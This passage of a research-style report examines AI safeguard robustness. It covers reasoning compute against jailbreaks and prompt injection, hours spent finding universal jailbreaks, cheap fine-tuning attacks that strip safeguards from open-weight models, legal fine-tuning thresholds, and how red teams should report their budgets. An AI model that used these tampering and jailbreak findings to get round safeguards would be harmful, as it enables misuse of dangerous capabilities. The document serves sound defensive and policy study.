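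Defenders can also spend more compute, by letting a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In many tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had not been trained against the attacks.

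Most of those tests had a clear right answer. In one, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42 to a sum, and in another to make it output a particular word after reading a web page. More reasoning was a much less reliable defence against requests for harmful information, where even people disagree about what breaks the rules. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it wasn't clearly a violation, and more reasoning didn't stop this. In a few cases a little extra reasoning helped the attacker at first, perhaps because the model needed it to follow the malicious instructions.

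*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 open-weight models. When the limit on reasoning was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent, while the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B refused stayed at around 70 per cent.

Those results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful material in the reasoning, longer reasoning made models less robust. One model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Each extra token is another chance to write something harmful, so longer reasoning may reduce safety overall if the provider shows it to users. Hiding the reasoning helps, but attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses tools while it reasons may act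 on an injected instruction before it reaches its answer.

According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning also seems to add more robustness to models that are already robust, and it helps less robust models only when the attack is weak. It is therefore a poor substitute for safety training.

A model with 32 billion parameters uses about 10^15 FLOPs to generate 16,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 6 × 10^12 for 100 tokens. The larger figure is about twice the 5.04 × 10^14 FLOPs that GCG needed against the finished Tulu3, and the provider uses that much compute on every request that reaches the full 16,000-token limit, including harmless ones.

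### Budgets in human hours

Attacks on closed services with filters are often limited by how much time skilled people can spend on them. Developers and governments therefore measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a Claude model protected by prototype filters, and none had found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it that February. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four got past all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

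The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The institute's own experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one.

Anthropic's 3,700 hours and the institute's seven hours are easy to confuse, but they measure different things. The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, including those who made no progress, and average 11 hours each. The seven hours are the time it took to reach a success. A developer could increase the total just by inviting more people, whatever their skill.

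At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours raises the cost of finding a jailbreak from $17 to $700. That is a large improvement, and $700 is far more than the few cents of compute used in the GCG tests, but it wouldn't deter a serious group. The seven-hour figure depends on the institute's expertise, and a beginner might need weeks or never succeed.

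## Compute limits for fine-tuning in SB 1047 and in later laws

Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have regulated the developers of very large models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill set a compute limit for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations to determine which company was responsible for a modified model. It did not require safeguards to withstand that much fine-tuning.

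### Covered models and their derivatives

The bill's main duties applied to the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, there were two ways to create one:

- train a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- fine-tune a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a compute cost of more than $10 million.

Both integer and floating-point operations counted. The developer had to reasonably estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training or fine-tuning began.

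A "covered model derivative" was, roughly, a copy of a covered model that had not changed enough to count as a new model. The definition included exact copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified other than by fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Many of the developer's duties also applied to derivatives.

Suppose company A publishes the weights of a covered model. If company B fine-tunes a copy with 10^25 operations, for $19 million, the result is a derivative, and A's duties extend to it. If company C uses 4 × 10^25 operations, for $76 million, the result is a new covered model and C is its developer. In its June analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described responsibility as switching to the party that did the fine-tuning. Company A's safety plan would still have had to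 describe how its tests dealt with the possibility that someone would use its model to create another, dangerous covered model.

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered. On that reading, a company could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10^25, and stayed outside the bill despite using 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

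### From a quarter of the original compute to a fixed number

Early versions of SB 1047 set no limit on how much someone could change a model before it stopped being a derivative. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that anyone who released open weights might therefore have been liable for unrelated models that other people later built from those weights.

Under Wiener's first solution, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. People who fine-tuned a model could apply this rule only if they knew how much compute the original had taken, so developers who allowed fine-tuning had to give them enough information to work out whether they had exceeded 25 per cent.

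In June 2024 the Assembly committee replaced the limit of 25 per cent of the original training compute with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the new limit was slightly higher, at 30 per cent. For a model trained with 10^27 operations it was only 3 per cent, so responsibility would have passed to the person fine-tuning much sooner. The fixed limit also made the duty to disclose training compute unnecessary, and the final bill omits that duty.

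The committee had doubts about its own number. It read the bill as making the original developer guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of the original compute, and wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". To illustrate, it cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Thirty per cent of 13 trillion tokens is 3.9 trillion, about 20 million times the number in those examples.

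The committee responded by letting a state agency revise the threshold from 2027. The final text, also in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the agency to consider how much compute had gone into models known to be dangerous, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. The agency didn't specifically have to consider how little fine-tuning it takes to remove a safeguard, although the committee had raised that problem.

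Amendments in August added the $10 million test. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a permanent protection for open-source developers. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could change that amount. The amendments also clarified that only a person's own fine-tuning counted towards the limit, since an open model may already have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before that person downloads it.

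### What the developer had to do about fine-tuning

No duty in the final bill required a safeguard to survive a stated amount of fine-tuning. The duties that came closest were these:

- Before training, write a safety plan with a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or something comparably serious.
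- In the plan, describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of later modifications.
- Before release, take reasonable care to put in place appropriate safeguards against critical harm from the model and its derivatives.
- Keep a record of the tests and results, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.
- Don't release the model if there is an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative will cause or materially enable a critical harm.

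The second duty covers tampering most directly. The bill defined a later modification as any change to a model's capabilities, and its examples included fine-tuning and "removing safeguards". The bill set no minimum compute for a modification, so a developer would have had to consider even attacks that used very little. But the developer could have chosen how many steps to test, and could have complied with this duty by accurately describing a small test.

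The ban on unreasonably risky releases could have had more effect. If an open-weight model became dangerous after $100 of fine-tuning, its developer would have struggled to argue that releasing it was reasonable. A tamper-resistant safeguard might have helped, but the developer could also have filtered the training data or kept the weights private. A court would have had to judge whether the remaining risk was reasonable, which it could not have done from a number of operations alone.

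Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a dangerous capability counted even if it appeared only after fine-tuning. A later clause limited this to modifications by outside experts trying to demonstrate the capability, which nearly describes a red team. The June version dropped that clause but still required developers to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that derivatives were safe. In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance". Reasonable care is the usual standard in American negligence law, and means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

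To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A company that tried 100 steps of fine-tuning when its competitors tried 10,000 might therefore have struggled to defend itself. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that, under existing law, a developer could breach its duty of care if malicious users can easily adapt its model to cause serious harm. They present tamper resistance as a way to reduce that risk.

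Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Such incidents included the critical failure of controls that limit how people can modify a model, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If researchers had shown that $100 of fine-tuning could break the safeguard on a dangerous open-weight model, the developer would probably have had to report the failure.

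### The missing cheap derivatives

The August amendments left a problem in the definition of a derivative. A fine-tuned copy counted as one if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this sets a maximum amount of compute and a minimum cost. A copy fine-tuned for $12 million would be a derivative, but one fine-tuned for $100 would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The same would be true of the copies produced by nearly every realistic tampering attack.

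The result is even stranger for attacks that don't involve fine-tuning, such as those Kuo and colleagues used against TAR and SEAM. A copy modified without fine-tuning was a derivative however much compute the modification used. Removing a safeguard without training would therefore have produced a derivative, but removing the same safeguard with a few minutes of fine-tuning would not.

The legislature is unlikely to have intended this. The June version of the definition had the maximum but no minimum cost, so the $10 million minimum was apparently added to both definitions at once. It protects people who do small amounts of fine-tuning when it is part of the definition of a covered model, but in the definition of a derivative it would have released the original developer from some duties in the cases where the developer's safeguards mattered most.

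A court could have avoided the literal reading in several ways. It could have read "the cost of which" as part of the description of the upper limit, so that any fine-tuning below that limit produced a derivative. It could have held that a lightly fine-tuned copy was still a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and was therefore covered. Or it could have relied on the duties that applied to the original model, since releasing a model that anyone can cheaply make dangerous may "materially enable" the harm that follows. The duty to describe how tests assessed later modifications didn't depend on the definition of a derivative.

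The wording confused at least one legal commentator. Inside Global Tech wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but the text set that number as a maximum.

### What the thresholds buy

At the earlier rental price of $2.74 an hour, and with the chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 5.3 × 10^17 operations per dollar. The bill's four thresholds then work out as follows:

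| Threshold | Operations | Cost | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test for a new model | 10^26 | $190 million | 69 million |
| Cost test for a new model | 5.3 × 10^25 | $100 million | 36 million |
| Compute test for fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 | $57 million | 21 million |
| Cost test for fine-tuning | 5.3 × 10^24 | $10 million | 3.6 million |

A company with 10,000 H100s would need about 87 days to reach the fine-tuning limit. At these prices the compute tests are harder to meet than the cost tests, because anyone who uses 3 × 10^25 operations has already spent far more than $10 million. The cost test would start to matter only if the rent for an H100 fell below 48 cents an hour for fine-tuning, or below $1.44 for new models.

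In 2024 some people expected that the cost tests would soon decide which models were covered. The blogger thezvi cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips, and predicted that the price would probably fall below $100 million within the year. The $190 million estimate is higher partly because of the speed and rent it assumes. The same work would cost about $290 million on the newer B200 at its late-November rent. A developer with a model near the threshold could therefore have reached different conclusions by basing its estimate on different chips, although the bill required the estimate to be reasonable.

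SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This might have exposed someone trying to retrain a frontier model in secret, but it would not have caught someone who rented a few chips for an afternoon to remove a safeguard.

### The limit compared with tested attacks

The 1,000-step attack in the earlier example, on a model with 8 billion parameters, takes 7.9 × 10^17 FLOPs. The fine-tuning limit is 38 million times as large, or 19 million times if the training examples are twice as long. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because the model is far too small for the bill to cover. Its pre-training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs in the example, less than a hundredth of the compute for a covered model.

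For a fairer comparison, take a hypothetical covered model with 500 billion parameters that learned from slightly more than 33 trillion tokens, which requires just over 10^26 FLOPs. Each token of fine-tuning costs 62.5 times as much as on the smaller model. The table shows what three of the earlier tests would cost if attackers used the same amount of text on this model:

| Test | Limit divided by compute in the original test | Limit divided by compute on the covered model | Cost on the covered model |
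|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,000-step attack on TAR | 38 million | 610,000 | $94 |
| The *Deep Ignorance* attack (305 million tokens) | 2.4 million | 33,000 | $1,700 |
| All 28 attacks on TAR, three times each | 340,000 | 5,500 | $10,400 |

A larger model therefore narrows the gap, but even the whole set of attacks on TAR would use less than 1/5,000 of the limit. Someone could fine-tune the hypothetical model on 10 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, compared with 16 million in the 1,000-step attack.

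The number of tokens might also have to grow with the model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the model's pre-training compute. An attack that used the same share here would take 5.6 × 10^22 FLOPs and cost about $106,000, and the limit is still 540 times higher. Researchers disagree about how the share changes with model size, but it would have to rise to 30 per cent for the attack to reach the limit.

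Given these figures, the Assembly committee's doubts look justified. To prove that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning up to the limit, a developer would have to spend $57 million on a single full-length run, which would test only one combination of settings. Showing that a safeguard fails costs much less, because testing can stop as soon as it breaks, which might be after $94 of fine-tuning.

Every published tampering attack described here used far fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, so none would have made the attacker the model's developer and moved responsibility to them. Criminals also have little reason to care about that legal status. The limit would have mattered mainly to companies that wanted to build a substantially new product on someone else's model.

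### Whether developers can answer for other people's fine-tuning

Opponents argued that developers could not control what others did with their models. NVCA, an association of venture capital firms, wrote in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that it was impractical to expect developers to certify a model as free of hazards "even if someone removes all the protections". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source software, compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They objected especially to the requirement that developers identify tests that would show derivative models to be safe.

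The word processor is a weak comparison because it doesn't give the criminal any knowledge. The bill also excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But the technical part of the objection is sound, because in the published tests, attackers with small budgets broke every open-weight safeguard they seriously tried to break. No developer could honestly have given a guarantee covering all fine-tuning up to $57 million.

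Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, attacked the thresholds more broadly. It correctly noted that the fine-tuning test then had no minimum cost. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the June version already defined a developer as someone who did enough training or fine-tuning to create a covered model. The firm also warned that three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was their total training compute, and the test concerned fine-tuning of a model that was already covered. According to Wiener (2024), no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

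A letter to Wiener on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats argued that smaller companies have access to advanced models only because bigger ones release them, and that liability for other people's misuse would make such releases rarer.

Wiener replied that developers could already be sued if their models contributed to harm, whatever the models' size. Under the bill, he wrote, only the attorney general could sue, and only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to evaluate its model or reduce the risk. (The final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety.) He also stressed that the bill would not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

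The August amendments conceded more to the critics. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and limited the bill to harm that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model hadn't materially enabled the harm.

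This is the legal version of the retraining argument. A developer is responsible only for what its model adds to the attacker's other options, just as a safeguard protects only up to the cost of the cheapest alternative. But the same test works against the developer of a leading open-weight model. If removing the model's safeguard costs $100 and building an equivalent model costs $190 million, the release has clearly helped the attacker. The developer would have a much better defence if an equally capable unprotected model was already available.

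The blogger thezvi defended the principle behind the limit, arguing that if someone fine-tunes a model with only a small share of the compute used to train it, the original developer has done most of the work and should bear the consequences. If any change to the model ended that responsibility, thezvi argued, open-weight models would in effect be exempt from regulation, because users can easily remove their safety measures.

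The two sides disagreed less about the technology than about what the law should do about it. If cheap fine-tuning can remove the safeguards on open-weight models, critics could conclude that developers shouldn't be responsible for modified copies. Supporters could conclude that developers shouldn't release the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. The final bill was closer to the supporters' view, but only for models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If a model couldn't do much to help someone cause a catastrophe, a broken safeguard would have had few consequences under the bill.

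### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and compute. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large system's basic functions, whether or not people used it in high-risk settings. He didn't mention modified models or the 3 × 10^25 limit for fine-tuning.

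The point about smaller models applies to safeguards too, because an attacker who needs only a narrow ability may find it in a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the bill would have required nothing of that model's developer. This is a reason to cover more models, or to choose them by their abilities, but it doesn't show that the largest ones should go unregulated. Replying to the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that the companies building this technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

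### California and New York after the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. When the legislature passed it, Wiener's office described it as the first law in the country to require transparency about safety plans for the most advanced models. The largest developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, must publish a report on each model they release and a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller companies that reach the compute threshold have lighter reporting duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they deal with the risks.

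SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no separate limit for fine-tuning and no category of derivatives. A developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the same total as the original training, so a company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later added 3 × 10^25 would be covered. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 operations of their own. That is over three times SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning and would cost about $190 million.

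The law therefore specifies even less than SB 1047 about how much tampering a safeguard should withstand. A developer may publish its red team's budget when explaining how it manages risk, but doesn't have to test any particular number of steps.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It had no threshold for fine-tuning, but it also covered a model distilled from a covered model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. SB 1047 had left out distillation, which is one of the attacker's alternatives, though the $5 million threshold is far above what a narrow imitation might cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

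### The European one-third rule

The European Union has a rule much closer to SB 1047's first attempt. Its AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider. Generally, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so a company might have to document its own training data but not the original developer's.

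A percentage and a fixed number can give very different answers for larger models. The table shows how much compute someone could use to modify another company's model before becoming responsible for the result, with costs at the same H100 price:

| Rule | Original model trained with 10^26 operations | Original model trained with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 ($48 million) | 2.5 × 10^26 ($480 million) |
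| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 ($57 million) | 3 × 10^25 ($57 million) |
| EU guidelines | 3.3 × 10^25 ($63 million) | 3.3 × 10^26 ($630 million) |
| SB 53 | 10^26 ($190 million) | 10^26 ($190 million) |

The percentage keeps pace with larger models, but many developers don't publish their training compute. California had tried to solve this by making developers share the information. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated, the limit is instead a third of the threshold at which the Act's rules start to apply. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the most powerful models, classed under the Act as posing "systemic risk", and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. At the H100 price, these amounts cost about $6.3 million and $63,000.

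Unlike SB 1047, the European rule can apply to models of the size that researchers attack. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example, the limit of a third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $460,000. That is 300,000 times the compute of a 1,000-step attack. The smallest substitute limit, $63,000, is about 380 times the total cost of all the attacks on TAR. So a person who strips the safeguard from an open-weight model would almost never become its provider under this test.

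The United States has no federal limit of this kind. Several bills to regulate the most advanced models were before Congress in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

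## What a defence paper should report about its red-team budget

None of these laws specifies how hard a developer must attack its own safeguard, so whoever runs the test decides how demanding it is. Readers can judge the result only if they know what resources the red team had. Makers of safes and secure electronics have long had rules for stating this, and researchers who publish defences could borrow several of them.

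### Ratings with stated limits

ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) defines the TL-15 rating. The expert's 15-minute attack, described earlier, covers only the door and front face. A separate class, TL-15X6, also covers the body, so a buyer whose safe stands against a thin wall knows to ask for it.

The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that the 15 minutes include only the time when tools are touching the safe, and that a real burglary takes much longer. The test also needs a definition of a break-in, which Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* gives as opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face.

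Tests of AI safeguards need the same details. Testing a safeguard only against fine-tuning leaves out other attacks, just as testing only a safe's door leaves out its walls. A red team also needs a score at which it counts the safeguard as broken, equivalent to the six-inch hole in a safe test. Rosati and colleagues used 60 per cent for biosecurity questions. The compute for one successful run, like net working time, leaves out the planning and the failed attempts.

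The comparison fails for open-weight models. A TL-15 safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, presumably so that a thief can't take it home and work on it for a week. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can work on it without interruption, so the test budget has to reflect everything the attacker is prepared to spend.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, describes attackers in more detail. Its evaluators' manual is Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2007). Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain*, a conference talk, lists the five factors that make up an attacker's "attack potential":

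- elapsed time
- expertise
- knowledge of the product
- window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attacker gets
- equipment

The developer states the attack potential the product is meant to resist, and the evaluators test whether it does. A product can therefore pass even if the evaluators know of a weakness, as long as exploiting it takes more than the stated potential. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) also addresses the evaluators' own effort, in an opening foreword on the workload of an evaluation at the most demanding level.

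Compute is not one of the five factors and would fall under equipment and time. For a tampering attack, a defence paper should report compute separately so that readers can compare it with the compute needed for retraining.

### Choosing the budget from the attacker feared

Qi and colleagues advise developers to limit their claims to a clearly defined threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, and to test the defence thoroughly against it. If the threat model allows a certain kind of fine-tuning, a defence that fails against it has failed, even if it withstands many other attacks. Qi and colleagues accept modest threat models, and count it as progress if a safeguard survives only the harmless fine-tuning that ordinary users do, provided its developers claim no more than that.

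A paper can also overstate how its defence works. The RepNoise paper says that the method removes information about harmful behaviour. But when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on just 100 harmless examples, it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions, so the information was probably still in the weights.

To choose a threat model, a developer can begin with the harm it fears and ask who would try to cause it. RAND, an American research institute, offers a ready-made scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect models from theft. It sorts attackers into five classes, from one person working for several days to a thousand people working for years, and gives each a maximum budget for a single operation. The table shows how much compute each budget would buy at the earlier H100 price, and compares it with the pre-training compute of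 two earlier examples, the 8-billion-parameter model and the hypothetical covered model:

| Attacker | Budget | FLOPs | Share of pre-training, 8-billion model | Share of pre-training, covered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 5.3 × 10^20 | 0.07% | 0.0005% |
| Lone professional | $10,000 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Crime syndicate or insider | $1 million | 5.3 × 10^23 | 74% | 0.5% |
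| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | $10 million | 5.3 × 10^24 | 7 times | 5% |
| Leading state agency, top priority | $1 billion | 5.3 × 10^26 | 740 times | 5 times |

RAND was considering break-ins to computer networks, and a real attacker would spend much of the money on people, so the FLOP figures are upper limits. They are still useful for judging the size of published tests. All the attacks on TAR together would cost about $166, a sixth of an amateur's budget.

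A claim of tamper resistance stops making sense against an attacker who can afford to retrain the model. In the table, both kinds of state operation could retrain the smaller model several times, and a crime syndicate could nearly afford to do it once. Only the richest attacker could pay to retrain the covered model, so its developer could usefully test the safeguard against budgets of up to $10 million. If attackers have a cheaper alternative, such as an equally capable model without safeguards, the developer can stop testing at that alternative's price.

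There are two reasons to set a larger red-team budget. Attackers may know better methods than the red team does, or discover them later, so a test that stops at the attacker's budget leaves no margin. The developer also has to plan for the richest attacker who might publish a copy of the model with the defence removed, even if it is mostly worried about amateurs, because they could use that copy.

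### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

When OpenAI prepared to release the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it started from a hypothetical attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives this attacker technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker can do a lot of further training but lacks the expertise and compute to train a comparable model from scratch.

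Wallace and colleagues acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own training software. Further reinforcement learning reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left the model's general ability intact. Most defence papers would have ended there, but Wallace and colleagues expected the safeguard to break and went on to ask how dangerous the model could become without it. They trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

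In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four internal tests and one point better on the fourth. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" level of danger. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a competing open-weight model, with browsing.

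The hacking exercises barely helped. Without hints, neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open-weight models but would not substantially advance what such models could do. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

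They acknowledged several weaknesses. They had relatively little training data, used simple tools, and did not restore the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training text. They also did no malicious fine-tuning on the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understated how dangerous those models could become.

The study is a good model for choosing an attacker, but it reports its budget poorly. "Seven figures" covers everything from $1 million to just under $10 million, and it describes the imagined attacker's budget, not what OpenAI spent. Wallace and colleagues give no FLOPs or chip-hours, and the step axis on their chart of training progress has no numbers. *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to compare its attacks with those in other studies, notes that the OpenAI study didn't report the number of examples, batch size or number of steps. A reader can't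 tell whether the attack cost $20,000 or $5 million, and the result is much more reassuring if it cost $5 million.

### What to report

A paper about a defence should give the following information about its red team:

- Access and knowledge of the defence. Knowledge can replace compute, as it did when Qi and colleagues worked out how TAR disrupted fine-tuning.
- Compute for each run and for all runs together, in FLOPs and as a share of pre-training. The total shows how hard the red team tried, and the figure for one run shows what the next attacker would pay. The method of counting matters too. *Deep Ignorance* measured about 8.3 FLOPs per parameter for each token in pre-training, instead of the usual six, mainly because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. Anyone who used 8.3 for pre-training and six for the attack would understate the attack's share by more than a quarter.
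- The number of configurations and random seeds, including those the team tried and dropped. Results can depend on luck, and a long list of attacks may contain many near-repeats. Ehghaghi and colleagues published the uncertainty across their ten seeds for each result.
- Data: how many examples the team used, where they came from and what they would cost to collect. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a beginner would have.
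- Queries, and how many the provider would allow. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but on a live system they would risk discovery.
- Human hours and skill, including time spent on ideas that failed. If beginners fail to break a safeguard, we learn little about what experts could do.
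- The date of the attacks and the prices assumed. Readers need both to update the cost later.
- The worst result as well as the average. An attacker can choose the method that works best. Hossain and colleagues report both figures, because the average also gives an idea of how much searching an attacker would have to do.
- Success at several budgets. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure safety and general ability after every 100 steps of fine-tuning. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. They also found that models sometimes got worse and then temporarily recovered, which a single measurement at the end would miss.
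- Where testing stopped, and whether success was still rising. Glarou and Jaggi avoided an arbitrary limit by measuring how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. Their result is therefore the price of a successful attack. A red team that stops earlier has only a lower limit on that price for the attacks it tried.
- Loss of usefulness, both from the defence and from the attack. Ordinary users bear the first, while the second may leave the attacker with a model too damaged to help. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their limit on the second loss from 10 to 20 per cent, harmfulness rose further, so the paper has to state the limit it used.

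Combining all this into one score can mislead. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply a model's error rate on hazardous biology by its general ability and average the product over the attack. This penalises defences that ruin the model, and TAR came last of 11 models with 0.145. But an ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.334, more than any of the three defended Llama models, perhaps because it knew less biology to begin with.

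The two parts of the score are more informative than their product. TAR's average error rate on hazardous questions was about 92 per cent, while random guessing among four options would give 75 per cent, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all.

### The list applied to *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* describes its attacks better than most papers. The ten earlier studies it surveys show why a common list would help. The longest attack in each study ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and the largest dataset from 2 to more than 54,000 examples. The table applies the list to the paper's main fine-tuning attack on models with filtered pre-training data.

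| Item | What the paper discloses |
|---|---|
| Access and knowledge | Full access to the weights. The attack used the collection of papers that supplied the filter's list of suspicious terms. |
| Compute per run | 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. FLOPs not stated, but about 1.3 × 10^19, or 1/1,800 of pre-training. |
| Total compute | Four runs, so about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs. Compute spent on choosing the settings not disclosed. |
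| Configurations and seeds | Two runs that adjusted all the weights and two that trained a small added set, all at one learning rate. Settings tried beforehand and seeds not disclosed. |
| Data | Two passes through an existing collection of research papers, which other researchers can apply to use. |
| Queries | Not a constraint, since the attacker runs the model. |
| Human hours and skill | Not disclosed. |
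| Date and prices | Published in August 2025. Chips named, but dates of the attacks and rental price not disclosed. |
| Worst and average result | Average and spread of the four runs. Worst run not disclosed. |
| Several budgets | Yes, in charts that follow the scores during fine-tuning. |
| Stopping point | After the second pass. No comment on whether scores were still rising. |
| Loss of usefulness | Several general tests of the filtered models before the attack. No such results for the models after this attack. |

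Even the running time is ambiguous, though one extra word in the paper would have made it clear. According to the paper, "these attacks" took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The four runs took 136 chip-hours if that was the time for each run, but only 34 if it was the time for all of them. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, and at 40 per cent of top speed the four runs would take about 35 chip-hours, so the 17 hours more likely covered all four.

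The most important omission is the number of settings the researchers tried. They say they did their best to make the attacks strong and warn that other attacks could probably get more out of the models, but a reader can't tell whether they chose the learning rate from three candidates or thirty. Rosati and colleagues later found that tripling the learning rate made a filtered model relearn the subject much faster.

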